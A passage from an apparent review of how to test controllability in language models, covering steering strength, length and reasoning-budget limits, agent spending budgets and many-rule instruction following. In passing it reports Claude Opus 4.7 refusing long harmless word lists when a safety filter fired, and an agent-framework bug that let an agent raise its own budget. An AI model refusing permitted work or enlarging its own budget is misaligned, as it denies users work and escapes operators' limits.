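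For most behaviors, the slope across all steering strengths from 1 to 20 was negative. A tester who reported only that slope would conclude that steering worked backward, although it worked as intended at low strengths. The useful range also varied. A few formatting behaviors benefited from stronger steering, and a "vegan" vector peaked at higher strengths when the researchers built it from more examples.

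People can notice these gradations, at least for some emotions. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people gave over 7,000 ratings to texts steered toward six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Strengths around 0.15 reliably made the emotion stronger and kept the text understandable. After removing variation from other sources, steering strength accounted for 62 percent of the variation in ratings for disgust and 54 percent for fear, but only 4 percent for surprise.

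Automatic scores were usually a good substitute for these readers. Human and automatic ratings of text quality had an average correlation of 0.78, but the lowest correlation was 0.16.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods of steering a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, toward honesty and compassion. With one method, the shift in the model's activations grew steadily with the strength setting, to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. With the other two, it reached only about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion. These are distances inside the model, so they don't show which method made the text more compassionate.

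### What else changes as the strength rises

The broadest evidence on side effects comes from SteerScope, a set of tests that Yang, Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026 in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, with up to 500 concepts. A judge model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures covered areas including fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals.

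For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. The table gives some results for the smaller model on English prompts, with each method at the strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. Changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
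| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, a learned method that steers every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The last row shows the kind of vector that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed. Its losses in relevance and fluency were almost as large as its gain in the concept. On prompts in four other languages, the gain was the same, but relevance and fluency each fell by about 0.6.

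No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did without a larger average side effect. This average weights all eleven measures equally, but other weightings are possible, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. The same result held for at least 99.8 percent of the sets. When the weights favored just a few measures, it held for 89 percent of sets with the smaller model and 92 percent with the larger.

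This comparison doesn't show which method controls degree better. The prompt had only one setting, while A-PSR had fourteen, and a three-level score can't show whether an operator could get a moderate amount of a concept on request. The judge is also imprecise. In an earlier check of the same scoring method, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's ratings correlated with each other.

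Some weak steering improved scores on unrelated tests. This is compatible with the theory that steering always does damage, because the theory is about predicting ordinary text, and a model can get worse at that while answering more exam questions correctly. On a test of general knowledge, some of these gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the vector. The direction of the steering therefore mattered, and a small random disturbance would not explain the gains.

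How steering compares with prompting also depends on the behavior. Bas and Novak found that steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting the same model. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency, but it seems unable to supply the facts and vocabulary that an impersonation needs. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted answers. The steered average appears to include steering strengths far above the one where scores peak, so it probably understates how relevant answers are at a well-chosen strength.

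### The objection that "formality 0.7" means nothing

Many of these tests rely on numbers that no user has in mind. On Chang and colleagues' scale, which depends on the texts they collected, a formality of 0.7 corresponds to 60.5 points on the part-of-speech formula. Another collection or scorer would put 0.7 somewhere else. When Cheng and colleagues asked models for numerical formality scores, part of the large average error may have arisen because the model and the scorer placed 0.7 at different levels of formality.

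Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, note that people use vague phrases like "more concise" and "not that concise" to convey how much of a quality they want. Their system turns such phrases into sliders and treats a style as an intensity that can be ordered but has no unit. In a study with 12 participants, people got closer to a target style with the sliders than with prompts alone.

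The sliders suggest that a tester can answer the objection by checking the order of the results, which doesn't require trusting the numbers. Suppose a model is asked for texts with formality levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the texts score 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.71. The mean absolute error is 0.21, hardly better than the 0.24 of a model that always scores 0.5. But each higher request produced a more formal text, and a random order would match the requests only 1 time in 120. Relabeling the scale would not change this result as long as the new labels kept the same order.

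The reply also applies to the direction of a change. The finding that texts became more formal when the prompt asked only for more difficulty doesn't depend on what 0.7 means. The total errors of 0.452 and 0.770 do depend on it, because they add up distances on four scales with no common unit. The evidence that models have side effects is therefore stronger than the evidence of their size.

Correct order isn't enough for useful control. The five texts in the example cover only 0.16 of the scale, and readers might not be able to tell them apart. A tester should also report the range that the commands cover and ask people to compare texts from neighboring settings. For a steering vector, the order holds only up to the peak, so the test should find the peak.

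For some properties, a tester can tie the requested number to a familiar scale. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* offers five difficulty levels and defines each as a range of US school grades, using the average of four readability formulas. A teacher can understand a request for a sixth-grade text, and a program can check whether the text meets it. Formality has no such scale, so an operator who needs a particular degree of it would do better to supply example texts than a number.

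## Language models given limits on length, spending and number of rules

A program can count the words, tokens, steps or dollars a model uses, without an invented scale. A program can also stop the model at the limit, so a violation rate alone can't show whether the model followed the limit itself. An agent that never spends more than 10 dollars may be following its limit, or software may be cutting it off.

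### Requested word counts

Zhang and colleagues ran the length benchmark LIFEBench on 26 models. It covers ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words. Each of its 360 tasks is paired with every length in three wordings ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), which makes 10,800 requests.

The imaginary summarizer that always writes 250 words would satisfy six of the ten maximums and four of the ten minimums, although it ignores all of them. On exact lengths it would score about 12 out of 100, nearly all of it from the requests for 128 and 256 words. All 26 models beat this baseline on exact lengths, with scores from 26.7 to 75.4, but only three reached 60. On maximums, 19 models scored above 90, but this is much weaker evidence that they can control length.

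Scores on exact lengths fell as the requested length grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 70 at every length up to 128 words, then dropped from 81 to 37 between 256 and 2,048 words. From 4,096 words on, no model stayed above 40. At 8,192 words, more than 10 percent of responses on average stopped early, refused the request or avoided it in some other way. When the researchers gave the models longer texts to continue, 21 of the 26 models followed length requests less closely.

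*Plan-and-Write* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with most models making smaller percentage errors on targets of at least 500 words than on shorter ones. With its best prompt, Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by 2.7 percent on average, compared with 61 percent in LIFEBench. The prompts differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the very short and very long requests in LIFEBench. An average length error is hard to interpret without knowing the range of lengths tested.

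### Why models count badly

Language models read and write tokens instead of words, so nothing in their input directly gives a word count. Zhang and colleagues had models append a word count to each text they wrote. The models exceeded short limits and reported counts that were too low, while they fell short of long limits and reported counts that were too high. An inaccurate running count could explain this pattern, though the wrong lengths and wrong reported counts could both have another cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words and revised, which helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones.

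In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to improve counting by training four small models to state how many words their own earlier outputs contained, while also rewarding them for hitting requested lengths. Scores on three length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average, and scores on general ability fell by 1.5 points. But the method was only 4.6 points better than the strongest alternative, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the counting exercise.

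Limits can also be stated in tokens. *Length Value Model* repeats the LIFEBench sweep this way, using each model's own tokens. The model no longer has to convert between tokens and words, but it still has to keep count. The scores aren't comparable with the original LIFEBench scores.

### Word limits and newer models

The planning benchmark tests only one length limit, 3,000 words, but it includes many models from 2026. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted the words in each brief before cutting it at the limit.

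| Model | Average words | Briefs that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |

Fable 5.1's average length was within the limit, although most of its briefs exceeded it. The provider's content filter cut off nine of its briefs, and the shortest brief had 101 words, so the interrupted briefs probably lowered the average. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed within the limit every time, while two other models from the same developer usually didn't.

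Models also struggle with very short limits. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked models for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Gemini 3.1 hit the target in 21.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.0 percent of cases, respectively. Its average output stayed between 2.4 and 2.9 words whatever the target, so the 21.6 percent is not evidence that it was controlling its length.

The setup may have contributed to this. The audit set a limit of 120 tokens and found no sign of cutoffs, because the saved outputs had at most 15 tokens. But if those counts leave out hidden reasoning, the model may have used most of the 120 tokens before it began to answer. That would also explain why about a tenth of the model's outputs were empty.

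### Limits on reasoning

Many models now write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, which costs time and money. *s1* (2025) measures how well a method controls the length of this reasoning:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max}\big]$$

Each $a$ is the number of reasoning tokens used in one evaluation. The tester chooses $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ in advance, and the score is the share of evaluations whose token count falls between them.

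A perfect score here is weak evidence that a model obeys. A model that always reasons for 2,000 tokens gets 100 percent whenever the range includes 2,000. Software can also produce a perfect score by enforcing the limit itself. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes *budget forcing*, in which a program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning when it reaches the limit, so the model has to start its answer. This keeps the reasoning within the maximum even if the model would otherwise have continued.

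Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow the limit itself. They added "Think for $n$ tokens" to mathematics problems, with $n$ between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\big|\,n - \text{length}\,\big|$$

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3, so a correct answer that misses by that much scores 0.7. A wrong answer scores 0 even if it is exactly the right length.

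On mathematics problems, the trained model's mean error was about 3 percent for targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and on other subjects it was 20 to 40 percent. The formula averages the lengths before comparing them with the target, so overruns and shortfalls cancel. The average miss must therefore be at least as large as the reported error and could be much larger, although the individual lengths that Aggarwal and Welleck plotted were usually close to the target.

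L1, which was trained to follow the limit, solved more problems than the same starting model with budget forcing. The difference was 20 to 25 percentage points at 512 and 1,024 tokens, where budget forcing often enforced the limit by interrupting the reasoning halfway. Part of this gain may come from L1's extra training in short reasoning rather than from knowing the limit.

A second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as a maximum. Its training multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that is 0.5 at the limit, rises for shorter reasoning and falls gradually for longer reasoning. A correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong answer within it, so this training discourages overruns but does not rule them out. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another model first with the exact-length reward and then with the maximum-length reward,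 using limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Effort settings and hard caps

Commercial interfaces now offer a hard cap on tokens and a separate setting for effort. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) set the effort to "high" and the cap to 24,000 tokens when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On Anthropic's interface the cap covers the reasoning and the answer together, so a model that reasons for too long gets cut off before it answers. A tester who counted only tokens would record that the model stayed within the limit, even though the user got no answer.

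An effort level such as "high" doesn't specify a number of tokens, so testers can't calculate a tracking error. They can only check that higher levels lead to more reasoning and, ideally, better answers. Raising the effort level can also make the answer itself longer. In the planning benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5's briefs grew from 1,584 words at low effort to 2,321 at high effort under the same word limit, while GPT-6 Astra's grew only from 2,260 to 2,375.

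A tester can separate obedience from enforcement by running the model with the limit stated in the prompt but no cutoff, and again with neither. The difference between the two results is the effect of stating the limit. A third run with both the stated limit and the cutoff shows what users will get.

### Agents with a budget for many turns

An agent has to spread one budget over many steps, so an early mistake leaves less for later steps. As with the robots searching a home, a higher success rate under a larger budget doesn't show that the agent uses the number it was given.

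Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough tests of such budgets in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing code. Each trained agent had one kind of limit, on steps, tokens or calls to the apps. The prompt gave the total budget, and after each step the agent saw how much was left.

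They report two scores for each budget $b$:

$$U(b) = P(\text{solved and cost} \le b) \qquad\qquad \text{Comp}(b) = P(\text{cost} \le b)$$

The first measure is success within the budget. The second is compliance, measured without software that cuts the agent off at the limit, so that it reflects the agent's own behavior.

Telling the models their budget did not reliably keep them within it. Before any extra training, the larger model solved 37 percent of tasks within a 36-step budget, and the smaller one solved 19 percent. Under token limits, the larger model stayed within its budget in fewer than half of its episodes. Training on task success alone improved both scores, but the agent then used roughly the same amount whatever its budget was.

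After training with penalties for overspending, the agents used more steps and tokens when they had a larger budget, including at budgets that did not occur in training. They also did better than the untrained models on a second benchmark without further training. They saved steps partly by putting several app calls into one step. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the penalized agents made about 1.9 calls per step, and with 32 steps they made about 1.5 to 1.6. The agent trained only on success made about one call per step at every budget. Limits on app calls had less effect because the number of calls depended mostly on how hard the task was.

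### Success against compliance

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks with the same budget.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within budget | 60 | 55 |
| Failed within budget | 10 | 40 |
| Solved over budget | 20 | 2 |
| Failed over budget | 10 | 3 |

Agent A solves more tasks within the budget than agent B, but its compliance is 70 percent, compared with 95 percent for B. If software stops every run at the limit, A is the better choice. If nothing stops the runs and overruns cost money, B may be better. A tester who reported only success would recommend A. Ranking the agents by compliance alone would favor B, but an agent that quit immediately would score higher than both.

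The choice of reward in training moves an agent along this trade-off. Take an agent close to its limit with a probability $p$ of finishing in time, which will overspend otherwise. Under a rule that pays 1 for success within the budget and 0 for everything else, continuing is worth $p$ and quitting is worth 0, so continuing is always at least as good. If an overrun costs 1 point instead, continuing is worth

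$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

and quitting is better whenever $p$ is below one half.

Lamb and colleagues' results fit this calculation. The rule that deducted a point for overspending generally gave the highest compliance, but its success rate within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's at each budget. The gap was 3.3 points for the rule that only withheld the reward, and 7.6 points for an agent that software stopped at the limit during training. That agent never saw what happens after an overrun, so enforcing a limit during training seems to be a poor way to teach it.

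A more complicated penalty, based on how often and how far the agent overspent, produced the smallest gap, 2.9 points. Each method had only one training run per setting, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.3 is too small to mean much.

### Estimating the cost of a task

An agent that can't estimate how much of its budget a task will use can't plan well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a stated limit, then replayed each run up to a given point and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible within the budget.

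The test covered five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and warehouse planning. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models' estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Models that solved more tasks did not reliably give better estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most research questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges contained the true cost more often (36.5 percent of the time, against 23.1 percent for Opus).

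Even these poor estimates were somewhat useful. Stopping runs that the model labelled impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This tests how well a model makes estimates about its budget rather than whether it obeys the budget, since a model could estimate well and still overspend.

Agents may also overspend because they get the arithmetic wrong. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes a test that keeps the budget at 10,000 dollars for 500 questions and varies the price of a tool call from zero to 10,000 dollars. The agent can afford a call for every question at prices up to 20 dollars, but only one call at 10,000 dollars. One version of the prompt states how many calls remain, and another gives only the price, the budget and the number of calls made so far. An agent that overspends only with the second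 prompt is probably miscalculating.

### Software that enforces the budget

A cutoff is safer where an overrun would do real harm, but it also needs testing. *Token Budgets* catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. In one of its experiments, an agent framework limited runs to 20 steps, but the runs still cost between 118 and 881 percent of the budget, depending on the model. Limiting steps doesn't cap spending when the price of a step can vary so much.

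The catalog's remedy is a program that estimates the cost of each call beforehand and refuses any that might exceed the remaining budget. This works only if the estimate is never too low. A simplified version of the program underestimated the cost of prompts that included tools, so it allowed calls it should have refused.

*Concordat* (2026), another program for running agents, limits each response to the number of tokens left in the budget and stops the run when any budget reaches zero. An agent that hands work to another agent also hands over part of its budget. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. That version also kept running after the dollar budget was spent. The developers fixed both faults in the next version. A tester should try such cases deliberately, because ordinary runs would rarely reveal these faults.

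### A target of 50 percent that became 89

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied a rule for stopping agents early on two benchmarks of long research and engineering tasks. With a target of 50 percent, the rule used 89.0 percent of the full running time on AutoLab and 44.6 percent on EdgeBench. Most of the apparent overshoot on AutoLab comes from comparing percentages of two different things.

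The target is a percentage of the time the benchmark allows, whereas the 89.0 percent is relative to the time agents took when nothing stopped them. On AutoLab, agents finished on their own after using an average of 52 to 62 percent of the allowed time. Half of the allowed time is therefore 80 to 96 percent of a full run, a range that includes 89.0 percent. On EdgeBench, the recorded runs last for the whole allowed time, so the two percentages are equivalent.

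Converting the AutoLab figures to shares of the allowed time gives a much more orderly response curve.

| Target | AutoLab, share of full run | AutoLab, approximate share of allowed time | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.5% | 24–29% | 23.3% |
| 37.5% | 67.2% | 35–42% | 35.5% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 46–56% | 44.6% |
| 62.5% | 100% | 52–62% | 60.7% |
| 75% | 100% | 52–62% | 69.1% |

The agents use more time as the target rises, but this levels off once the target reaches the time they would have taken anyway. This is correct behavior, since a system should not use more of a budget than it needs.

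The rule also does not guarantee that the model under test will stay within the target. It predicts how much the score will still improve, subtracts a penalty for the extra time, and continues if the result is positive. Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty so that runs by other models stayed within the target on average, then applied it unchanged to the model under test, which may use a different share.

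Nobody gave the agents a limit, either. The researchers replayed recorded runs and worked out where the rule would have stopped each one. The results are evidence about an outside stopping rule. They don't show whether an agent would follow a time limit in its prompt, or how it would have changed its plan if it had known about the limit.

### Raising the number of rules

A limit on length or cost is one instruction, but a long prompt may contain dozens. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale in 2025, a test that asks models to write a business report containing every word on a list. The list grows from 10 words to 500. With 500 words on the list, the best of the 20 models tested included 68 percent of them.

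Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarizes how those models declined. Reasoning models such as o3 followed nearly every rule up to some number and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When there were many rules, the usual error was leaving out a word. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially with 150 to 200 rules. With fewer rules, position made little difference, and with many more, the errors spread over the whole list.

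These results are out of date. The software company Arize repeated the test in May 2026, and its report, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, describes newer models that included all 500 words. Arize had to build a list of 10,000 words to find the models' limits. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words at nearly every number of words up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000.

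Claude Opus 4.7 often refused long lists, apparently because some combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the request was impractical. These failures don't look like forgetting, and a tester should count them separately from missing words because they need different remedies.

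### Five thousand rules or seven

Vasileva also tested GPT-5.5, along with 14 other models, on prompts that mixed rules about words, sentence counts, structure and logic. GPT-5.5 did best, but it satisfied all the rules in a prompt less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

The gap between 5,000 rules and seven comes partly from how the results were scored. Arize counted the share of rules that the model followed, while Vasileva's figure requires the model to follow all of them at once. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words is still missing 50, so it would fail by Vasileva's standard. The rules also differ in difficulty. A required word needs to appear only once, but a rule about sentence length applies to every sentence.

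Averaged over Vasileva's 15 models, the share of rules followed with $k$ rules in the prompt was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

With eight rules, models followed each rule 41 percent of the time on average, and followed all eight in 5.7 percent of cases. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. If every model had followed each rule 41 percent of the time, independence would give a rate of only $0.41^8$, or about 0.08 percent, for all eight. The 5.7 percent rate is compatible with independence because the models differed so much. A model that follows each rule 95 percent of the time would follow all eight 66 percent of the time, and a few such models raise the average well above 0.08 percent. Testers should therefore calculate the rate of following all the rules separately for each model.

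A model that never writes a perfect answer may still follow most of its rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about required words, word counts, paragraphs and the like. With 80 rules, no model wrote a perfect answer in 160 attempts. But a model with a 95 percent chance of following each rule, independently of the others, would write a perfect answer only 1.7 percent of the time, so it could also have produced this result. Reports should therefore give both the share of rules followed and the share of perfect answers.

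Kutomanov proposes measuring a model's capacity as the number of rules it can handle, reported with an uncertainty. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so all the rules are equally simple and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The model is old and the task artificial, but the method separates the number of rules from their difficulty.

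### Which rules models drop

Language models are worst at following rules that require counting, even when given only one rule. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98 percent of the time and avoided commas every time, but produced the requested number of sentences only 73 percent of the time. Adding rules widens such gaps. Vasileva found that each added rule reduced success on rules about structure, as a share of its original level, about twice as much as success on rules about words.

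The order of the rules made almost no difference in that test, which went up to only 12 rules. This fits the IFScale finding that models follow late rules less well mainly in much longer lists. Eliav compared putting the rules in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message. With 160 rules, using the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one, so the results don't support general advice about placement.

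Researchers disagree about why extra rules hurt performance. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute much of the decline to tension between rules, which becomes more likely as the list grows. Vasileva found little interference between pairs, but her program removed contradictory combinations before the test, so her result can't rule out conflict as a major cause in ordinary, unfiltered prompts. Both mechanisms probably matter, and a tester can estimate how much each contributes by running a prompt with and without its conflicting rules.

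Revising or retrying helps only a little. In Elder and colleagues' experiments, the share of rules followed rose by up to 7 percentage points with two rules and up to 4 with ten when models revised their answers. Vasileva found that self-correction or choosing the best of five attempts let models handle one or two more rules, and that planning beforehand made no difference.

The method used to check answers can matter more than any of these remedies. Kutomanov cites a test with ten rules in which a judge model rated 65.7 percent of answers as fully obedient, while the rate was 21.3 percent when a program checked the same kind of rules.

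Rules can also make a model worse at its task. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, arithmetic problems came with rules about the form of the answer, and one rule lowered a model's accuracy from 93 to 27 percent. A tester who scored only the form could have rated that model as obedient, so testers also need to score the task, with and without the rules.
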